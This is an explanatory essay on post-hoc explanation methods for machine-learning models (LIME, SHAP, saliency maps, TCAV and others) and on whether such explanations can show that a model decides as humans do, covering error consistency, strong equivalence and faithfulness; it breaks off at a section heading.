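# Can explanations made after training show that a model decides as humans do?

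## Learned models and the methods that explain them after training

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose numerical settings come from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and courts in the United States use them to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for producing *post-hoc explanations*, which account for a model's decisions after training without changing the model. An explanation may be a heatmap over an image, a score for each fact in a loan application, or a synthetic picture. People often see in these explanations the reasons they would give themselves, and conclude that the model decides as a person does and is free of error and bias. Whether that conclusion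 follows depends first on what the methods compute.

### How a model comes out of examples

Training needs examples with known answers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a neural network to name the object in a picture, using 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of many small units. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its *weights*, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step (often replacing negative results with zero) and passes on the result, called its *activation*. The last layer gives one score per label.

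The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. The training program measures how bad they are with a *loss*, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. It then computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the average loss over the examples is small. Nothing in this procedure favours weights that people can interpret or that match the considerations a person would use.

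The weights of a very small model can still be informative. If a credit score is 3 times income minus 2 times debt, anyone can see that income raises it and debt lowers it. But even simple weights need careful interpretation. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

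A deep network is much harder to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) note in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that its internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables. The effect of any one weight also varies with the input and the other weights. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe the network's state in terms of pixel values and activations, whereas people think in concepts such as "striped". Labelling individual units does not reliably translate that state into human concepts. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a study of an image network, includes a unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, a mixture that matches no human concept.

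### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A function can easily be one without being the other. A company may keep a short formula secret that an employee could understand in a minute, while a large network can be incomprehensible even though anyone can download its weights.

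A *black-box model*, in the sense relevant to explanation, is a learned model whose internal computation people cannot follow, even when they can read its weights. This is separate from having limited access to a model, such as *query access*, which lets someone only submit inputs and see outputs. Some explanation methods need only query access, and their inventors say that they "treat the model as a black box", meaning only that the method does not use the model's internals. Other methods need the gradients, the activations or the training data, which an outside auditor of a commercial system may not have.

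### Methods that need only queries

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which replaces the model with a simple one that approximates it near a single case.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many variants of the input by removing parts at random.
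3. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the variants that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to these results, using only a handful of parts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In an example by Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. LIME is therefore a *feature attribution*, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The choice of parts limits what the explanation can show. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of patches will show this.

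SHAP also produces feature attributions, but takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

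Here $F$ is the set of all features, $|F|$ is their number, and $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that feature $i$ makes when the features are revealed one by one, taken over every possible order. The shares $\phi_i$ add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its expected output when no feature is known.

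Most models cannot run with features missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitutes for the unknown values. These usually come from a *baseline*, the reference input or set of inputs against which an attribution compares the case being explained. Another option is to draw them only from cases that resemble this one in the known features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two procedures agree in general only if the features are statistically independent. Income and debt, for instance, are unlikely to be independent.

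Lundberg and Lee proved that, once $v$ is fixed, no other additive attribution has three properties together: the shares account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Computing the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, since twenty features already form more than a million groups. Practical versions therefore sample, or fit a regression much like LIME's with specially chosen weights. These versions only require querying the model, while faster variants for particular kinds of model, such as deep networks, use the model's internals.

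A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output, without assigning each input a share of the result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the bank refused her loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with £45,000. The method searches for a small change that produces the desired output, ideally the smallest, which they call the "closest possible world". Querying the model repeatedly is enough for this search, though gradients can speed it up. Several nearby changes would usually work, and the smallest may be useless to the applicant if it involves something she cannot alter. By design, a counterfactual describes how the decision depends on outside facts, not the model's internal logic.

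### Methods that need gradients

A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heatmap over its pixels. Simonyan and colleagues' version starts from linear models, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. Very close to a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient. The method then takes the absolute value of each entry, keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and draws the result. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the brightest pixels.

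This can go wrong when a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, collects gradients all the way from a baseline to the input:

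$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha\,(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the input, and $x'$ is the baseline, which for images is often an all-black picture. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The fraction is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point, and the integral averages it along the line. The factor in front is the difference between the input and the baseline for feature $i$. The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

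The credit score above, 3 times income minus 2 times debt, illustrates both formulas. The applicant has income 2 and debt 1 (in the lender's units), so her score is 6 − 2 = 4. The baseline has zero income and zero debt, so its score is 0.

SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders in which income and debt can be added. If income comes first, the score rises from 0 to 6, then falls to 4 when debt is added. If debt comes first, the score falls from 0 to −2, then rises to 4 when income is added. Income adds 6 and debt subtracts 2 in both orders, so the averages are +6 and −2. The gradients are constant along the line, so Integrated Gradients multiplies each one by the change in its input, which gives 3 × 2 = +6 for income and −2 × 1 = −2 for debt. The two methods agree, and the shares sum to the score of 4.

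That agreement depends on the model being linear. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and again a baseline of zero, so the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the first feature, because that feature, the smaller one, sets the output along the whole line from the baseline. The Shapley calculation assigns half to each, because neither feature raises the output until the other is present. Both sets of attributions add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

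*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces a method whose maps show less detail than older pixel-level maps but relate more clearly to one label. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The last scanning layer contains *feature maps*, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to every cell of every map and averages these gradients within each map to measure its importance. It then adds the maps together, weighted by importance, and discards negative values. For two well-known networks the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the photograph. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat, whereas some of the older pixel-level maps look nearly the same for both animals.

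### Units, concepts and training examples

*Feature visualisation* produces a synthetic image that strongly activates one unit of a network. The weights stay fixed while the image changes, the reverse of training. Starting from random noise, the program repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Without further constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but that people can't interpret, so practitioners add a penalty for noise or jitter the image between steps. A single image can still mislead people about what the unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, a unit's optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, but further images, made to differ from one another, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture in general, and the real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon.

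In Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the user starts by naming a concept. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the user collects some striped images (about 30 were enough in some of the experiments) and some random ones, and runs them all through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The direction from "random" to "striped" is the concept vector. For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which it would. The score counts only the sign of each effect, so a weak but uniform influence can score as high as a strong one. Any set of images yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh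 random images, and drop concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half. The method needs access to both activations and gradients.

All of these methods take the trained model as given. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, go back to the training data to estimate how a prediction would change if one example had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would take far too long, so influence functions estimate the change from the gradient of the loss on that example, the gradient on the case in question, and the curvature of the loss around the final weights. These estimates give a ranking of the training examples. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident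 in its prediction, and a negative score means it would become more confident. The derivation assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have, though Koh and Liang still found the estimates informative. The method requires the gradients and the training set.

### What people hope to gain

According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), this work gained much of its momentum from two events in 2016. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme on explainable AI whose central aim was user trust, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many read as granting a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues find no legally binding right to explanation in the text, but they still want people to receive explanations so that they can understand a decision, contest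 it, or learn what to change before applying again.

People most often want explanations so that they can trust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who sees which symptoms led to a diagnosis and can use her own knowledge to accept or reject it. They also used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right 94% of the time on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 71% had used feature attribution; 59% wanted to enhance trust and 53% to debug a model, and 44% said that the explanations had helped significantly. The sample was small and made up of people already inclined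 to use the tools, and their satisfaction does not show whether the explanations were accurate. Lipton observes that people also ask for interpretable models out of concern for fairness, because accuracy figures give little assurance that a model which predicts reoffending does not discriminate by race.

Lipton also separates two meanings of "interpretable" that are often confused. *Transparency* concerns how the model works, including whether a person could step through the whole calculation, make sense of each part, or prove something about the training procedure. *Post-hoc interpretability* concerns what else people can learn from a model after training, which may be useful even if it doesn't show how the model works. Lipton gives the example of people, who explain their decisions in words that others find helpful, even though the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from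 the one that produced the decision. Similarly, a program that classifies a tumour as malignant and retrieves similar earlier cases gives a doctor something to check, even if she doesn't know how it arrived at the classification.

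## What it means for a model to decide as a human does

The claim that a model decides as a person does can mean at least four things: that it gives the same answers as people, makes the same errors, relies on the same cues, or follows the same procedure. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and evidence for one often gives little support to the next.

### Four kinds of likeness

"Human-level" performance roughly means that a model gives the *same answers* as people, or is right about as often, on a set of mostly ordinary test cases. Such a model may still make different mistakes from people. Two doctors who each misread 20 of 100 scans may have misread the same 20 or entirely different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with image networks that were about as accurate on ordinary photographs, at around 96%. On altered images, such as line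 drawings, the two groups' errors barely coincided.

*Same errors* means that the model and people fail on the same cases, though they may use different cues. Suppose a person recognises animals by their outline and a model recognises them by their fur texture. Heavy blur destroys both cues, so the person and the model fail on the same blurred photographs and succeed on the same sharp ones. But if shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the person would answer "cat" and the model would answer "elephant".

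*Same cues* means the model's and the human's decisions depend on the same features of the case, so that altering a feature changes both decisions in the same way. The steps from features to decision may still differ. In Pylyshyn's example from *What is Cognitive Science?*, a computer and a schoolchild use the same digits and get the same sum, but the computer works in binary, with operations the child never learned. Geirhos and colleagues mention two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different methods.

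Saying that a model and a person follow the same procedure is different from saying that they give the same answers, make the same errors or use the same cues. Those similarities concern how outputs vary with inputs, so an investigator can test for them with ordinary cases, hard cases and deliberately altered cases. But even if a model and a person gave the same output for every possible input, they could still reach it by different steps.

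### Strong equivalence and how to test for it

Cognitive scientists met this problem long before deep learning, because they also have to infer hidden procedures from behaviour. Dawson (2022), in *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, explains the terms Zenon Pylyshyn introduced for it. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, or series of steps, built from the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn calls the functional architecture. Dawson's example of only weak equivalence is ELIZA, a 1960s conversation program that fitted pieces of the user's sentences into templates, and that some users were very hard to convince was not human.

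Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, states the condition on algorithms more exactly. Every intermediate state of one procedure must correspond to exactly one state of the other, and the corresponding states must occur in the same order. He explains that outputs alone can never show that two procedures meet this condition, because if one algorithm produces a given set of outputs, indefinitely many others do too. For example, a program that finishes by adding *n* and one that finishes by adding 2*n* − *n* always give the same answers but pass through different states.

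Pylyshyn's proposal was to look at by-products of the processing. Three of his tests concern the algorithm.

- **Relative complexity.** Two systems with the same algorithm should find the same problems hard. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a short list and then judged whether a new item was on it. If they checked the list item by item and stopped at a match, "yes" answers would need only half as many comparisons on average, so response times should rise half as steeply with the length of the list. In fact they rose equally steeply for "yes" and "no", which suggests that people scan the whole list even after finding the item.
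- **Error evidence.** The kind of mistake can reveal how a system stores information. People who try to recall words they have just read tend to confuse words that sound alike, evidence that they hold them in memory as sounds.
- **Intermediate states.** Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. They mapped one person's attempt as 238 successive states of knowledge, then wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80% of the map.

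The remaining test, *cognitive penetrability*, concerns the architecture. If changing a person's beliefs changes how a mental function operates, that function is not one of the architecture's basic operations. For example, people who imagine a map take longer to shift their attention between places that are further apart, as if the mental image had a size. But when a researcher asked them only for the compass bearing from one place to the other, distance made no difference, so the delay had come from what people took the task to be.

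All of this evidence is indirect. Pylyshyn (1979) wrote that a quite different kind of model could easily produce the response times that had persuaded others that people rotate mental images continuously. Buller argues that timing can favour one algorithm over another only if each kind of step corresponds to a kind of brain process, so psychologists must also study the brain to identify the procedure. Comparisons with language models depend on a further assumption. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) describes the common practice of treating a word's surprisal, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns it, as a stand-in for the time a person would need to respond.

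In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and call it neither attainable nor desirable for AI, because brains and computers are such different machines. They would instead count two systems as strongly equivalent if both show seven features of working on a problem, including trial and revision, responsiveness to feedback, and tolerance of uncertainty. These features may be a good test of whether a system works at a problem at all. But they can't show that a model reached a diagnosis by a doctor's steps, because by the same account a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site goes through the same cycle of trial and revision. People who say that a model "reasons as we do" normally mean something closer to Pylyshyn's standard.

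### Measuring shared errors

Errors are easier to compare than procedures, and they are informative, because two deciders who follow the same procedure should tend to fail on the same cases. A raw count of agreements is misleading, though. Two very accurate deciders agree on most cases simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use a corrected measure, *error consistency*:

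$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both deciders are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if their errors were independent, given their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$.

If two deciders are each right 80% of the time, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the cases and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they agree on 0.76 of the cases, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Out of 100 cases, they share 8 errors, compared with 4 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 errors and −0.25 if they shared none.

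The measure records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a model that mistakes it for a car count as agreeing. A high κ also does not establish that the person and the model use the same procedure, as the sorting programs and the blurred photographs show. A low κ is stronger evidence that their procedures differ, provided it is compared with the κ between people, which is well below 1 because people have lapses and differ in skill.

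### How far the errors of models and people coincide

In 2020, image networks hardly resembled people in how they decided. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks and ten people on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the combined pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, led a ranking at the time of how well networks predict brain activity. Its κ with people was 0.066, slightly below that of a network from 2012. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its mistakes were much more like those of a standard network than like people's.

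Later models are closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images for testing models that learned from huge web collections, gave values between 0.15 and 0.45. These are still far from 1, and they do not measure progress exactly because the images differ from those of 2020. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by grouping distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. It found that vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, were the most consistently human-like across levels of difficulty. No model came near the overall agreement between people. But under moderate distortion, when a model and a person both got an image wrong, several models chose the same wrong label almost as often as another person would.

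Claims that one model is more human-like than another need caution. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the scores in a well-known ranking by repeatedly resampling the data. People still agreed more with each other than models did with people. But every model's range of plausible scores overlapped with those of its neighbours, so the data were too limited to support the order of the ranking.

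Better models will not necessarily decide more like people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with how often it gives the typical person's answer. Accuracy exceeds this agreement by the share of cases that only the model gets right, minus the share where it repeats people's error. If people typically misjudge 20 of 100 pictures, a model that gets all 100 right agrees with them on only 80. Beyond a certain point, then, a developer has to choose between a model that is right more often and one that makes the same errors as people.

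### Looking where people look

A heatmap seems to reveal something closer to shared cues. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 49 people who viewed 200 photographs. Some described the scene, while others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. They then trained four captioning models for the same tasks and compared people's gaze with the models' *attention weights*, the numbers that determine how much each part of the image contributes at each step.

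The correlation between two people's gaze maps averaged only about 0.27 in one task and 0.25 in the other. Models that generate text with an LSTM, an older design, reached 81–89% of that level, while models with a Transformer, the design behind current language models, reached 47–74%. By this measure the LSTM models looked more human, but their attention was spread thinly over the image and changed too little between tasks. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people. The Transformer models' attention was more sharply focused but changed too much, with a correlation of about 0.35. A single alignment score would not have shown that each design resembled people in one respect and differed from them in another. Some developers now train models directly on human gaze, which can raise such a score.

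Even a perfect match with human gaze would not show that a model used the same cues. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. The experimenter had inserted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, though many of them had looked straight at it. Attention weights have a similar limitation because they show where information enters a calculation but not how it affects the answer.

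### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

A researcher might try to infer a procedure from behaviour by collecting far more behavioural data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how well this works in a setting where they knew the right answer. They started from 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. For each of 20 image networks, they fitted a linear transformation of the network's internal representation to predict these judgments as well as possible, and added enough randomness to match the variability of human answers.

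They then replaced the human judgments with artificial ones generated by one of the networks, fitted all 20 networks to those from scratch, and checked which one predicted new judgments best. If predictive success identified the underlying representation, the best predictor would always be the network that had generated the data. With millions of judgments, this happened less than 80% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method does provide information, but its errors were systematic and more data did not remove them. The main cause was the fitting, which changes the networks' representations so that they resemble one another.

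Identifying the right model is harder in real studies of human judgment than in the simulation. The simulation always included the true source among the candidates, but researchers studying people can't assume that any of 20 networks represents pictures as people do. More flexible fitting improves the predictions but makes the candidates harder to tell apart, and models that predict human ratings equally well can produce conflicting heatmaps.

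The dispute over Centaur is also about whether predicting people's choices shows that a model makes them the way people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues created Centaur in 2025 by training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts behaviour in tasks it was not trained on better than models that psychologists designed for those tasks, and the extra training made its internal activity more similar to human brain activity. Its creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Its range is a real achievement, because psychologists had long had separate models for memory, gambling and learning, and no single model that predicted behaviour in all three.

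In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accept Centaur's predictions but argue that it is an "ascription fallacy" to credit a system with human mechanisms because it performs like a human. Centaur's training rewarded agreement with human choices, so we should expect agreement whatever the mechanism. They also tested other language models on a standard experiment in which people make two successive choices and learn which ones earn rewards. These models had no training on the task and only retrieved a description of its structure, yet they fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Models without Centaur's extra training also closely matched brain activity.

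Systems that nobody considers models of the mind fit people's choices about as well as Centaur does, so its fit is not a reason to think that it works as people do, although this comparison does not prove that it works differently. Other tests that Richardson and colleagues summarise count more directly against Centaur. It can stop matching people when small changes of wording alter what a task means to them, yet it often still fits their choices when the experimenter removes the instructions or makes them misleading. People's behaviour depends on what they understand the task to be, as in the experiment with the imagined map, whereas Centaur may be extrapolating from the participant's earlier choices, which its prompts contain. Richardson and colleagues conclude that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to human cognition. The present evidence better supports that reading, which does not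 make Centaur less useful for prediction.

### The human side of the comparison

We can say that a model follows the human procedure only if we know what that procedure is, and for most decisions nobody does. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, report the complaint that modelling behaviour with a neural network merely replaces one black box with another. They still think the effort worthwhile, and recommend comparing response times and the course of learning as well as accuracy. Dawson notes that psychologists have rival theories for most mental abilities, and that one count found 24 proposed architectures for the mind. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that judging whether a model's language abilities rival those of people requires a separate theory of what people can do. The course of learning, at least,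 clearly differs. They estimate that a child experiences at most about ten million words a year, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from some 300 billion.

People also differ from one another. The κ of 0.331 between two people and the correlation of about 0.25 between their gaze maps are averages for simple tasks with photographs. In the odd-one-out experiment, two people who saw the same three pictures agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Judges and loan officers, who weigh many more considerations, presumably vary at least as much. People may therefore use a range of related procedures to decide, and a model could resemble one person closely and another hardly at all.

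People's own reports are also an unreliable guide to how they decide. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when an experimenter suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would. They accepted that such explanations can be correct, especially when the real cause is also the obvious one. Newell and Simon's puzzle-solvers were also better placed to report accurately, because they spoke while they worked and did not have to explain their choices afterwards.

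The reasons people would give for a decision may not be the ones that produce it. Someone who recognises their own reasons in an explanation, such as a heatmap, may therefore be matching one account to another, and each account could be wrong about the process it describes.

### Is it a double standard?

If people cannot inspect each other's reasoning, or even report their own, it may seem unfair for critics of black-box models to demand more of a machine. Patients trust surgeons without examining their brains, and courts accept verdicts from juries that give no reasons.

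The objection is right that where a model would replace a human decision, the fair comparison is with the people who now make it, and their reasoning is opaque too. But there are other grounds for trusting people. A surgeon has passed examinations, has a record of results, can answer questions about a new case, and may lose her licence. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, which helps them know when to seek a second opinion. Institutions add appeals, audits and independent reviews because a person's own account is not enough. Even so, people often trust too easily. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or from a colleague.

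Scale also matters because a model that reads every scan in a hospital has the same weaknesses each time, whereas fifty radiologists would each have somewhat different ones. Buying several models may not restore that variety. In all three of their experiments with altered images, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were, with a κ as high as 0.793 between two networks of different design.

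The objection also proves less about what explanations can establish than it may seem to. If people deserve trust because of their results and accountability, a model could earn trust in similar ways, through tests and oversight. That would be a reason to rely on outcomes, but it would not support the claim that a heatmap shows that the model reasons as a person does.

### Is likeness the right aim?

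Resembling people has some practical value for a model. A supervisor can more easily foresee mistakes of a familiar kind, and a model that uses the considerations people use may be easier to question and correct. But people focused on one task can miss something obvious, as in the experiments where participants failed to notice a gorilla. Shin also describes a study in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron toxicity because they had been asked whether the patient had melanoma.

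Shin found a similar failure in language models. Four models were given 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a separate danger such as a collapsed lung under pressure. They reported the danger nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in between 8% and 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The omission looks very human, but the mechanism is probably different, since these models lack the limited attention that constrains people. The resemblance is a defect here, and correcting it makes the system less like a single distracted reader. Shin found that a second, open-ended check restored every omitted finding in a trial with 24 scenarios.

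It can even help if a person and a model make different errors. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 4 cases in 100, and comparing their answers can flag the cases that only one of them gets wrong. If they err on exactly the same cases, both miss 20, and comparing their answers flags none of them.

A model that followed exactly the same procedure as a human loan officer would reproduce the officer's errors and any prejudice that shaped the officer's decisions. People who conclude from an explanation that a model "reasons like us and is free of error and bias" are therefore making two conflicting claims.

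### The argument from explanation to human likeness

The inference from a post-hoc explanation to a human way of deciding needs four premises:

1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It fits only one way of deciding.
3. The model decides in that way in cases that nobody has inspected.
4. That way of deciding is the human way.

An example from Buller shows how one premise can be true without another. A computer receives the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and returns each one unchanged. An observer concludes that it repeats its input, as a person following that rule would. That description fits all five cases, but so does the rule the computer is actually using, which is to calculate (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. For an input of 6, the computer returns 126 instead of the 6 that the observer would expect.

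How plausible it is that a model decides as humans do depends on whether one compares their answers and errors, their procedures, or the cues they use. Researchers can measure agreement in answers and errors directly, without any explanation, and they find that models partly agree with people, but less than people agree with each other. The claim that a model follows the human procedure is unsupported in most of the tasks that matter, because that procedure is unknown and a heatmap or list of feature scores doesn't describe a sequence of steps to compare with it. The remaining claim is that, in the cases examined, the model relied on cues that people also rely on. An explanation could support this claim if it is true of the model and if people are right about their own cues.

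## Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation can persuade people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The argument that a model decides as people do needs a faithful explanation, but people can judge only plausibility by looking at an explanation.

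An explanation can be convincing without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. Developers can train a program on reasons that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. Its explanations will sound right because it learned from people, but this training doesn't tie them to the classifier's calculation. Conversely, if a model recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful heatmap will highlight the grass and look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, for example when a judge sees a prediction that someone will reoffend and believes the reasons shown are the ones the model used. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they conclude designing explanations to be plausible is an ethical issue.

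### Why an expert's approval is not a test

Suppose a radiologist sees that a heatmap over a chest scan covers the lesion. She concludes that the heatmap is accurate and that the model relies on lesions, as she does. This reasoning is circular, because she wants to know whether the model uses the same evidence she does, and her only reason to believe the heatmap is that it shows that evidence. If it had highlighted a corner of the scan instead, she might have blamed the heatmap and kept her belief about the model, even though the model could have been relying on a hospital's mark in that corner.

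The problem is clearest with a method that ignores the model, such as software that outlines the most prominent object in any picture. Experts would approve of its heatmaps whether the model was good, bad or filled with random weights, so their approval would be no evidence about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations by how well they match the parts of an input that human annotators marked as important. A method must also explain a model's wrong answers, and people's reasons for the right answer are a poor guide to why the model gave a different one.

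Researchers have made the same mistake when testing explanation methods. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of explanations for a model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The testers assumed that the model relied on the subject of the sentence, so they counted explanations that pointed to other words as errors. But networks often use accidental patterns in their training data. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the word "sleeping" tends to appear when the second sentence contradicts the first, and models may rely heavily on it. A faithful explanation would then highlight "sleeping", and a human assessor would mark the explanation down.

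Even an explanation that helps people do their work may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

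A comparison with experts can still be informative once someone has shown by other means that an explanation method reflects how the model decides. A match between the method's heatmaps and an expert's attention is then some evidence that the model and the expert use the same cues.

### The tests with random weights

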